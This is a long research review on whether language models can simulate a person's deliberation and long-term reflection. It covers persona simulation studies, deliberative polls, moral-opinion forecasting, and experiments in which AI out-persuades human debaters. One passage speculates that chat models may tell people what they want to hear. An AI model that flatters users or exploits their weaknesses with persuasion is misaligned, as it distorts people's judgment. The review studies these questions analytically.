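These results are good evidence against using unmodified current models to predict even a short deliberation. They are weaker evidence about what a better-built predictor could do, because the tests put the models at a disadvantage in several ways.

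Each simulated Korean citizen's profile contained only five facts, which leave out nearly everything that would decide how a person weighs a nuclear accident against an electricity bill. Two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers to some policy questions 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. Richer profiles should help, but Park and colleagues' experiments suggest they wouldn't be enough. Their simulations used a long interview and surveys for each person and still exaggerated experimental effects nearly fivefold.

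Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model can write before it answers, and Wali and Tayyab did the same for GPT-5.1, which seems a strange way to simulate deliberation. When Wali and Tayyab prompted Gemini to reason step by step, its personas no longer reversed on any of the five questions about the other party, but they overshot almost as much as before. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in Qwen models gave little or no consistent improvement in predicting the behaviour of Kuaishou users. The models often wrote generic justifications instead of working out what a particular user was thinking. Predicting likes and purchases is a different task from weighing a political briefing, so more reasoning could still matter for deliberation.

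Some of the models were old, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already dated when Wali and Tayyab ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) gives some reason to expect progress. It found that generally more capable models tend to be better at predicting people, including how they behave over time. This ability was more closely linked to a model's knowledge than to its skill at programming or formal reasoning, and the improvement may not extend to groups that appear rarely in the training data. But newer models had no clear advantage in Jang and colleagues' comparison with national surveys, where GPT-6-sol differed from the public by 31 points on average and GPT-4.1-mini by 30.

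The people and the models were also tested under different conditions. The voters in America in One Room spent time with people from the other party, which may have reduced their hostility more than the briefings did. The models in the main test received only a briefing. The Korean panel heard experts and could question them, while the agents received a few sentences for each side.

Finally, these deliberations lasted from half an hour to a few days, so a model's failures on them may not carry over to longer reflection. A model that agrees with strangers too quickly might do better at simulating someone who thinks alone for years, because that person would talk to fewer strangers. Passing a short test wouldn't establish much either, since a model could reproduce all three days of the Shin-Kori session and still be wrong about whether Fred's doubts fade or last over a year.

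### What fine-tuning can and can't repair

Fine-tuning is the only remedy in these studies that brought the amount of change close to the human level. In DEBATE, it corrected most of the excess agreement on familiar topics and roughly halved Llama's errors in predicting how individuals' private opinions changed. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced most of the distortions they measured, and that it worked much better with interviews and surveys than with demographic facts alone. The problem therefore comes partly from training, and doesn't show that language models can't simulate a change of mind.

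However, fine-tuning trains a model on what real people did, so a model fine-tuned on half-hour chats learns that people rarely change their opinions much in half an hour. That helps it predict the next chat. But if the model simulates Fred reflecting for ten years, the same lesson could make him hardly change at all, however good the arguments he hears. The fine-tuned Llama did still move towards its partners' opinions about as much as people did. However, its training data contained no example of someone who resisted an argument for a week and then gave in, so it couldn't learn how often that happens.

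### A fairer test

A better test would begin with people whom researchers had interviewed at length, and give the models the same briefings, experts and conversations those people had. It would include current models with reasoning on and off.

Both people and models should go through the controls, in which some read about pasta, some think alone, and some just answer the survey twice. This would show how much people change for reasons unrelated to the arguments, and whether models change for the same reasons. Researchers should then score the model's prediction for each person separately, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. They should also compare the model with the simple prediction that nobody changes.

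The test should also cover people's reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) studied how people respond to ideas for a sunscreen and found that the reasons they gave helped to predict their choices. The reasons that language models generated for them didn't reliably lead to choices in the same way. A simulation could therefore predict which product wins without capturing why, and it would probably fail when a new consideration affected one reason but not another.

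For long reflection, the most informative version of the test would keep longer deliberations, as well as new topics, out of the training data. Researchers could fine-tune a model on hour-long conversations, then test it on deliberations lasting a day, a week and a month. If its errors levelled off as deliberations got longer, developers would have some reason to trust the model slightly beyond the longest test. If the errors kept growing, developers would at least know how quickly.

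Some of the data already exist. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue. Panels that question the same people repeatedly cover longer periods. The pandemic surveys that Zhang and Ma used to test digital twins ran in 16 waves from April 2020 to January 2021, and 1,177 people whose data were good enough completed at least eight. A model could use each person's first answers to simulate the next nine months, and researchers could compare the results with the person's real answers in later waves. But because those people were living through a pandemic, the test would measure how well a model predicts changes of opinion in ordinary life, under conditions that few would choose for careful reflection.

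## Does human judgment follow a trend that could be extended?

A developer who can't get a model to deliberate realistically might instead extrapolate from how people's judgments change over time. Suppose researchers record what Fred thinks about a question after a minute, an hour and a month. If his answers follow a regular curve, the developer could extend it to ten years without simulating his reasoning. Life insurers similarly use death rates to price a policy without knowing what the customer will die of. The method works only if judgments change regularly with time, and researchers have looked for such regularity over periods from seconds to centuries.

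### From fifteen seconds to eight minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) made the most direct attempt to predict slow judgments, which people reach through reasoning, research or discussion. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers planned to gather many quick guesses and a few slow judgments, and have a program learn how the two are related.

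In one task, volunteers answered Fermi questions, judging whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They weren't allowed to look anything up. In the other task, volunteers judged whether a political claim was true and could search the web. Each person gave a probability, then had two chances to revise it. The Fermi answers were due after 15 seconds, 75 seconds and just over four minutes, and the political ones after 30 seconds, two minutes and eight minutes. This produced 18,577 judgments from 619 people on Fermi questions, and 7,974 from 594 people on political claims.

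The program had to predict each person's slow answer, usually without seeing that person's quick answer to the same question. The score was the average squared error, so predicting 70% when someone answered 90% counted as an error of 0.04.

| | Fermi questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, with all slow answers in training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
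| Same method, with 97% of slow answers removed | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predicting the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

On Fermi questions, the best method kept 60% of its advantage over guessing when nearly all the slow answers were missing, so quick answers can partly replace slow ones. But the advantage was modest. The method fitted a simple regression to everyone's pooled answers to a question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering, so it can't make predictions for a question that nobody has answered.

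Predicting that people would be certain of the true answer did worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. A developer who knew the best answer to a question would still not know what Fred would conclude after a given amount of thought.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but the two differed too little. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so real differences between people were hard to separate from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the programs to learn which ones people find hard. The researchers recommended tasks that require participants to do more research, more answers from each person, and a record of the steps people take as they deliberate.

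The project page for *Predicting Slow Judgments*, on the website of the research organization Ought, lists the data-collection app as discontinued. Today's language models can understand the questions, which removes one obstacle, but slow judgments are still expensive to collect. Later datasets such as DEBATE record people's opinions before and after half an hour of discussion. That gives two points per person, too few to show the shape of a curve.

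### How many changes of mind are left?

In an earlier pilot, described in Evans's slides for a talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, paid participants answered Fermi questions after 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds. They counted as changing their minds if their probability crossed 50%, which happened for 13% of answers between the first and second deadlines, 13% between the second and third, and 6% between the third and fourth. For political claims, which had longer deadlines, the figures were 12%, 11% and 5%.

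People's answers seem to be settling down, but the data don't show how far this will go. Each Fermi deadline was four times as long as the one before, and getting from 320 seconds to ten years of eight-hour days takes about nine more fourfold increases. If the rate of change halves with each increase, there will be only about six more changes per 100 answers over the ten years. If it stays at 6%, there will be about 54. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to extend the observed rates of 13%, 13% and 6%.

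People's answers can also settle without being correct. The average of people's slowest answers was on the correct side for 79% of Fermi questions, compared with 59% for their quickest answers. For political claims, the share rose only from 56% to 65%, and individuals' squared error tended to rise with time because their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. A developer who ends Fred's reflection when his answers stop changing may only have found the point at which he became confident.

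### Settling during a conversation

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tracked how opinions changed over longer conversations. They recruited 266 American adults and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated a chatbot based on GPT-4o that started on the opposite side. They had to talk for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. A control group read a statement of the opposing view instead.

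Another model, GPT-4.1, then judged whether positions had shifted from one message to the next. The share of messages with a shift fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the chatbot. From the twenty-first turn onwards, both mostly kept their positions. People's final ratings were also close to their initial ones. On a five-point scale, they moved by an average of 0.87 points after debating the standard chatbot and 0.75 after only reading the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

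The apparent flattening of this curve has other possible explanations. The chatbot conceded much more than the people did, and the average gap between them fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, so people may have stopped moving because there was less left to disagree about. Conversations also varied in length, up to 25 turns, so the late turns come only from people who chose to keep arguing, and they may be unusually stubborn. Finally, human reviewers agreed with about 90% of GPT-4.1's labels, which is good enough to show a decline but not to measure a rate close to zero.

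Even a perfect measurement would show only that people's views stop changing within one conversation. Their views may start changing again after a night's sleep or a new book. If Fred's doubts last from one session to the next, as in the earlier example, he will look completely settled in every half-hour conversation until the day he gives up his principle.

### Philosophers eleven years apart

Professional philosophers reflect more in their work than most people do. In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 of them, from 99 departments, on 30 philosophical questions. They ran a follow-up survey in October 2020. The gap between the surveys is slightly longer than Fred's ten years.

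Results can differ between two surveys even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 philosophers accept a view. Over eleven years, 30 of them retire, including 20 who accept it, and 30 newcomers replace them, including 10 who accept it. Support falls from 50% to 40% although everyone who stayed kept the same opinion. People can also change their minds without changing the total, for example if ten adopt the view and ten others abandon it.

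PhilPeople, which hosts the results, offers three comparisons: between comparable departments, the same departments, and the same people. Only the last bears directly on reflection. That comparison leaves out answers that combine several views, because the 2009 survey gave few ways to express them, so it wouldn't show that a philosopher had come to think over the decade that both sides were partly right.

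Two surveys also can't establish a trend, since a straight line fits any two points, and they don't show why people changed their views. A philosopher may have encountered a better argument, or may have moved to a department where most colleagues held the other view. Bourget and Chalmers say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so even a steady shift in views could be a fashion.

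Answers from the same philosophers in 2009 and 2020 would still make a good test of a behavioural predictor. A developer could give it each philosopher's 2009 answers, have it predict the 2020 answers, and compare its score with the score from assuming that nobody changed.

### Forecasting moral opinion

Public opinion on moral questions has a longer record, and one theory explains its direction. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a study of 74 issues, which found that a position tends to gain support if people can defend it by appealing to fairness and harm. Support for gay rights rose quickly because the case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness, and the case against it on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves slowly because both sides have strong arguments based on fairness and harm.

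Researchers call this moral argument theory. It assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. To measure a position's "argument advantage", they ask people which arguments support it and which support its opposite. If 60% of people choose a fairness argument for a position and 20% choose it for the opposite one, the advantage on that argument is 0.4. The position's score is its average advantage across the widely accepted arguments, and ranges from −1 to 1.

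Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested the theory by publishing forecasts before the data came out. They forecast answers to the General Social Survey, and 60 of the questions they covered appeared in the next round, which the pandemic delayed until 2021. They compared their forecasts with two others, one assuming that past trends would continue and one assuming no change. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

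| | Direction correct | Typical error | Direction correct, without 14 items | Typical error, without 14 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 5.7 | – | 4.6 |
| Past trend continues | 60% | 5.4 | 61% | 4.3 |
| Argument advantage | 68% | 5.4 | 76% | 4.0 |

Moral opinion is partly predictable, and the arguments behind a position predict its direction better than its past trend does. But over three years, the forecast was hardly more accurate than assuming nothing would change. The survey had also switched from interviews at home to an online form, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, which probably added to everyone's errors.

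The 14 items concern police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. A police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, and a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, while the new survey was under way. On free speech for advocates of military rule, the argument-based forecast did worse than assuming no change. Strimling and colleagues excluded these items after seeing the results, so the 76% is less reliable than the 68%. They acknowledge that the theory can't predict shifts caused by such events, but expect the steady effect of arguments to matter more over longer periods. This fits their earlier test on old data, in which the method, starting from 2010, would have predicted opinions in 2018 with a typical error of 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change. However, that test used ratings of arguments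 collected years after 2010.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change. In the smaller datasets they had chosen in advance, the correlation was 0.87 for one international survey and 0.54 for another. Change in the earlier part of the record correlated at 0.66 with change in the later part, so trends do carry over, but earlier change explains less than half of the variation between issues in later change.

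The theory failed most clearly on equal rights for legal immigrants. Support fell, even though fairness and harm arguments strongly favour equal rights. The researchers suggest that this happened because the number of migrants had grown and people had become more worried about the economic consequences. The theory does not account for changes in the world, because it treats the arguments on each issue as fixed.

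### Nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried forecasting over much longer periods. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, and further trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on each century's texts, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. The researchers described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to thousands of moral questions.

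In one of their challenges, a program receives the preferences of successive centuries and must produce a model whose values are close to those of later ones. Some methods copied the current century. Others extended the past changes, either in a straight line or along a curve that lets the speed of change vary. Each method ran in two variants and with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. The table shows the better variant's score, where higher is better.

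| | Training method 1 (RLHF) | Training method 2 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Extend in a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Extend along a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 |

A method that makes no prediction scored highest at predicting the future, and extending a straight line was never the best choice. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, so the models may be too crude to settle the matter. In addition, Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it was trained on any medieval text, so the model for the sixteenth century already contained information about the abolition of slavery.

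A model trained only on texts from before a certain date would avoid that leak. A developer could train one on texts up to 1900, ask it how moral opinion would develop, and compare its answers with how opinion changed in the twentieth century. Success would be impressive, but events such as the two world wars and the introduction of the contraceptive pill also shaped opinion in that period. A correct prediction would therefore reflect the combined effect of these events and of people's reflection, and the developer would want to predict only the effect of reflection.

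### From a population to a person

According to *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025), American moral opinion has moved too fast for generational replacement alone to explain, so individuals must also have changed their minds. If arguments changed their minds, a trend in public opinion might seem to show where reflection leads.

But the theory's equations give different results for a population and for one person who hears both sides equally. In the model, people occasionally hear an argument for somebody else's opinion. When that opinion differs from their own, conservatives are equally likely to switch in either direction. Liberals switch to the position with the argument advantage with probability *s*, and away from it with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. As liberals switch, everyone hears arguments for the favoured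 position more often, so conservatives move towards it too. As long as there are some liberals, any advantage above zero is enough for the whole population to eventually adopt the favoured position.

Now suppose Fred reflects alone with a balanced library, so that half the arguments he meets favour each side. If he is a liberal in the model's sense, the long-run chance that he holds the favoured position is:

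1 / (2 − *a*)

With an *a* of 0.4, this is 62.5%. If Fred is a conservative, it is 50%. The population reaches 100% because its members hear more and more from the winning side, but Fred's library doesn't expose him to more and more of that side's arguments. So a developer who extended the public trend would be certain of a conclusion that Fred, on the same theory, might well not reach.

The model is too simple to describe real reflection, because its people never remember an argument or weigh two together. But it shows that a trend in public opinion can depend on who talks to whom as much as on the strength of the arguments. Favourable conditions for reflection would probably change who talks to whom.

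### Turning points

Extending a curve also assumes that the causes of past change will keep operating in the same way. In recent surveys, the global odds that a person finds homosexuality justifiable have grown by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in an evenly split society would reach 66% after ten years and 99.8% after a century. The same calculation in a society where acceptance had been falling would predict near-unanimous rejection, and neither calculation could predict a reversal.

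An individual's judgment can change even more suddenly. In an invented example from Evans's slides, Alice gives a claim about Keynesian economics a probability of 50% after 20 seconds and again after one, five and nine minutes. After days of research, she gives it 20%. A forecaster who saw only her first four answers would predict that she would stay at 50% indefinitely.

Sudden changes in individuals can add up to a smooth curve for a group. If a thousand people each abandon a principle abruptly, but on different days, the group's support for it declines gradually. A developer who had observed this curve could predict how many of the next thousand people would have changed after a year, but not which ones. Trends are therefore more useful for a proposal that combines many people's reflection than for one that relies on a single person. In both cases, the curve has to come from people who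 reflected for as long as the prediction covers.

A developer can check a simulation against such data where they exist. In the pilot, real people changed sides on 13% of Fermi questions between 20 and 80 seconds. If simulated people changed sides on 40%, something would be wrong with the simulation, even if every transcript looked sensible. Repeated surveys of the same philosophers could provide a similar check on changes over eleven years.

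## What happens when the simulated person meets an argument nobody has made?

A major reason to give Fred ten years is that he might come across arguments nobody has thought of yet. To simulate this, a developer needs a model with both competence and fidelity. Competence here means producing a new argument and judging whether it is sound, and fidelity means predicting how Fred in particular would respond to it.

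Models are now good at reasoning. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and a computer checked every step of the proof. But knowing that an argument is sound doesn't tell us whether Fred would follow it, care about it or change his plans because of it. We can learn that only from data about how people behave.

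### A sound argument that Fred rejects

Suppose Fred thinks that breaking a promise is always wrong. A simulated colleague makes a new argument that a promise lapses once both people have forgotten why they made it. The model finds no mistake in any step. The real Fred can't find one either, but he rejects the argument because his father used to explain away broken promises just as cleverly. A model could become much better at judging arguments without becoming any better at predicting Fred's response.

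A model that judges arguments well could predict a person's responses less accurately than a model that knows nothing about arguments. Suppose Fred hears 100 new arguments, half of them sound, and accepts 20 of the sound ones and 10 of the others. A model that judges soundness perfectly, and assumes Fred does too, would predict 60 of his responses correctly, while a model that assumes he never changes his mind would predict 70 correctly.

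Training corrects a model's tendency to mix its own opinion into its predictions when the data include people's reactions to the argument. A new argument has no such reactions, so the model's opinion can still affect the prediction. For example, the model may be 90% sure the argument is sound when Fred's real chance of accepting it is 40%. If the prediction falls halfway between the two, the developer sees a plausible 65% and can't tell from that number how much of it reflects the model's opinion rather than Fred's likely response.

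Making Fred more logical is easier to defend as an improvement in mathematics than in ethics, even if idealized preferences ought to follow from sound arguments. A moral argument needs premises, and a large part of the simulation's purpose is to find out whether Fred would accept them.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the writer's mind. Eight models played the writer and decided whether each reply had changed their view. The models were right 54–59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

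The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the writers, which is what we would expect if their answers partly reflected an assessment of the arguments that the models share. Replies that had fewer words in common with the original post were more likely to persuade the writers but less likely to persuade the models. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of novelty, but the result is a bad sign for simulating reactions to new arguments.

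All eight models were harder to persuade when asked to predict the writer's reaction as outside observers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the writer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 38% of its answers and wrongly rejected one in 8%. When it answered as an observer, those rates were 9% and 38%. The total error hardly changed, but most of the errors were now wrong rejections instead of wrong acceptances.

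The test was hard, since the models had only one post from each writer to go on. Some writers may also have changed their minds later in the discussion, which would appear in the data as a failure to persuade. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, did best but was still wrong 41% of the time.

Storing the person's beliefs separately from the language model should make it harder for the model's opinion to replace the person's. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener built on a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. Each new message updates the network. The listener scored 81 for human-likeness, close to the human reference score of 80, while ordinary prompted models scored 64. However, the network can represent only the beliefs somebody has put into it, and a new argument may depend on one that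 is missing.

### Forecasting how people react to messages

Simulations have worked better for groups. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would respond to the messages in each experiment. The 476 simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. Its accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, whose results it couldn't have learned in training.

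The study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology's economics school, points out that GPT-4 ranked messages well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, and the model was much less accurate on 15 large studies involving field experiments.

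A correlation can't reveal this kind of exaggeration. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with the real effects. Doubling every effect might only make the simulated Fred reach his conclusions sooner, but uneven exaggeration could change his conclusions. Suppose an argument for a view moves the real Fred 2 points towards it, and an argument against it moves him 3 points away. A model that doubles only the first effect will move the simulated Fred towards the view, when the real Fred would move away from it.

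Newer models exaggerate less when they forecast effects directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The studies' results all came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.8 points on an IQ test. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1, 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers, and 0.040 for predicting no effect. The real effect rose by about 0.86 for each extra unit of effect GPT-6 Astra predicted, so the model exaggerated only slightly.

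The models' uncertainty estimates were also reliable. Their 80% ranges contained the real result about 80% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. Yudkowsky's safeguards depend on reliable estimates of this kind.

However, these were new results for fairly familiar kinds of intervention, such as banning phones in schools. Calibration on such studies doesn't show that a model would also widen its range for an argument unlike anything in its training data. The models also forecast average effects for groups and didn't simulate anyone's thinking. A model may correctly predict that a message moves opinion by three points on average and still be unable to simulate the people whose responses produce that average.

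Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small language models on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, who took part in an experiment on 11 ways to influence climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted individuals' answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24–26 points on a 100-point scale compared with 23–24. But their errors in predicting the effects of the interventions were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

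Li and Ji tried several prompts for simulating people who had received no intervention. Showing the model examples of similar people's answers gave the most realistic responses, but it also increased the error in predicting the effects of interventions in eight of nine cases. For one model's predictions of how much people would do for the environment, that error rose from 8 to 44 points. A developer who adjusts a simulation until it matches Fred's ordinary answers could therefore make it worse at predicting how he responds to arguments. The models in this study were cheap and already old, so stronger ones may do better, but the developer would still have to test responses to arguments separately.

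Models predict individuals less well than groups. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (September 2026), 27 models predicted how Serbian adults would react to social media posts they hadn't seen before. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, the models matched 70.7% of 1,511 people's reactions, while always choosing the most common reaction would have matched about 79.3%. On a simpler test of likes and dislikes, scored so that always guessing "like" gets 50%, the best models reached about 65.5%. Giving the models more detail about each person hardly helped.

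### How far AI can move real people

Fred's simulated colleagues will probably be better at arguing than anyone he has met. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much skill at arguing affects persuasion. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Ordinary people moved their partners' views by 4.7 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Elite competitive debaters with eight hours of paid preparation moved them by 8.3 points, and AI by about 13.

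Among participants who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. A predictor trained on conversations between ordinary people would therefore underestimate how far Fred moves when an AI supplies the arguments.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So the experiment doesn't show that the AI found new arguments, or how people would respond to them.

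Success at persuasion also doesn't show that the AI understood the people it persuaded. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that most persuasion experiments can't distinguish a persuader who works out what the listener thinks from one who uses generic rhetoric. An AI that can persuade most people of a policy may still be unable to predict who will resist.

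*DeliberationBench*, published in March 2026, tested whether such changes resemble the results of careful discussion. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six AI models, either about one of 12 policy topics or about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the models weren't instructed to persuade anyone. Among people who discussed policy, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. This association was unlikely to be due to chance and didn't appear among people who talked about travel, but the shifts didn't necessarily match closely.

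The spread of opinion fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 after people talked with each other in the polls, but rose by 0.10–0.11 after conversations with AI. The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Perhaps the models told people what they wanted to hear, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. If Fred reflected with AI colleagues instead of human ones, he might hear many of the same considerations but be less likely to end up agreeing with other people.

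### When a search favours mistakes

Fred might hear a few arguments in a ten-minute conversation, but he could consider millions over years of reflection, especially if he can copy himself as Christiano's virtual person can. The copies would share the arguments that convinced them, so the most persuasive ones would spread. This amounts to a search for whatever persuades the simulated Fred, even if nobody intends one.

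A search like this also favours arguments whose pull on Fred the model overestimates. Suppose an argument's predicted pull is its real pull plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. For an argument chosen at random, the average error is zero. For the argument with the highest predicted pull out of 1,000, the error averages 2.3 standard deviations, and out of a million it averages 3.4. On average, half of that argument's predicted advantage over a typical argument is error. The share falls to a fifth if the model's errors vary only half as much as the real pull.

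Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that out of a million possible arguments, 100 trigger a fault in the model and make the simulated Fred completely certain of something the real Fred would find ridiculous. A developer who tests 100 arguments at random has about a 1% chance of including one of these. But if the copies pass on only the 50 most convincing arguments, all 50 could be among those 100.

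Selecting arguments for soundness instead of persuasiveness would avoid this problem when the arguments can be checked independently, as mathematical proofs can. In ethics, the only check may be to ask the simulated Fred, or another model with similar faults, whether the argument still seems right.

### Would the real Fred be reliable?

Even a perfect model wouldn't remove every danger, because some arguments may exploit weaknesses in Fred himself. An accurate simulation would show him accepting them, as he would in real life.

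In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that such weaknesses are likely. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different, and thinks even a well-meaning AI could cause them to fail. In a passage on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, Dai compares a human to a badly designed AI that has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

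If Dai is right, a developer could correctly predict what Fred would conclude after hearing a strange and powerful argument, and that conclusion might still be worth no more than the label an image classifier gives to random noise. Fred's response might also depend on trivial details such as wording, so there might be no stable conclusion to predict.

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. Others think reflection is dangerous and instinct is the safeguard. Someone with a grand theory of society may conclude that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, even though they feel instinctively that it is wrong. On this view, Fred's refusal to accept a clever argument about promises may be protecting him, and a predictor that leaves out his stubbornness removes that protection. But instinct has also supported cruel customs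 that people later gave up for good reasons, so it shouldn't always override reflection.

Defenders of idealized preferences can reply that the favourable conditions should exclude manipulation and let Fred take his time. That would help against dishonest colleagues. A wrong but irresistible argument that someone makes sincerely is harder to exclude, because whoever sets the conditions would have to recognize it in advance.

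People have also met new arguments for thousands of years without their values collapsing, which is some evidence against Dai's claim. But those arguments arrived slowly and came from people with similar abilities. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI can already change more minds than the best human persuaders tested. They don't show that anyone's judgment failed, since changing one's mind after learning more facts is often sensible. Dai's claim is therefore a plausible analogy that nobody has tested under the conditions it concerns.

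### New combinations and new ideas

A predictor is most likely to succeed with a new argument when it combines familiar parts. Suppose someone argues that Fred should keep a promise to a friend who has died because the friend's children are relying on it. Perhaps nobody has put this argument to him before, but there is plenty of evidence of how people respond to the wishes of the dead, to promises and to children in need. Models have successfully forecast the results of new experiments, which suggests that they can often extend such evidence to a new case, at least when predicting how the average person will respond.

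Models are less good at predicting interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, Fred's views about his father might change how he responds to an argument about promises. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Models also do worse on moral subjects. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but were less accurate on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

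A model trained on ordinary behaviour has little relevant evidence when an argument gives Fred a concept he has never had, or changes what he counts as a reason, because his reaction isn't a mixture of reactions that people have already shown. The model can still produce a probability, but it will be based mainly on the model's own assessment of the argument or on what it has learned about people in general. A mistake here is also more serious than a mistake about a single opinion, because the change in Fred's thinking may affect how he responds to every later argument.

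Developers could use past arguments to test where this boundary lies. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram that will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. In a later version by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the tram's path. Most people approve of steering but not of pushing. A developer could train a model only on texts from before 1967 and ask it what people would say about each case. The elements of both cases were already familiar by then, so a model that can recombine them should predict the difference. The developer could then repeat the test with ideas that had fewer and fewer precedents, to find when the model's predictions become no better than guesses.

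## Can a predictor follow a person who changes their own mind from within?

Over ten years of reflection, Fred may want to change how he thinks, as well as consider new arguments. People already try this. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people sometimes try to change how they feel because they think their feelings are wrong. Fred might begin with a new habit or a course of therapy, then try a drug. Because he exists only in a simulation, he could also edit his memories, enlarge his working memory (how much he can hold in mind and use at once), or copy himself and later merge the copies.

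### What the predictor would need to know

Call Fred's state *s*. It includes his memories, motives, abilities, habits and anything else about him that affects what he does. In situation *x*, he gives response *y* with probability *g(y | x, s)*. Ordinary experience alters his state gradually, while a deliberate modification *M* replaces it:

new state = *M(s)*

Fred's choice of *M* is one of his responses, so each version of Fred decides what the next version will be like.

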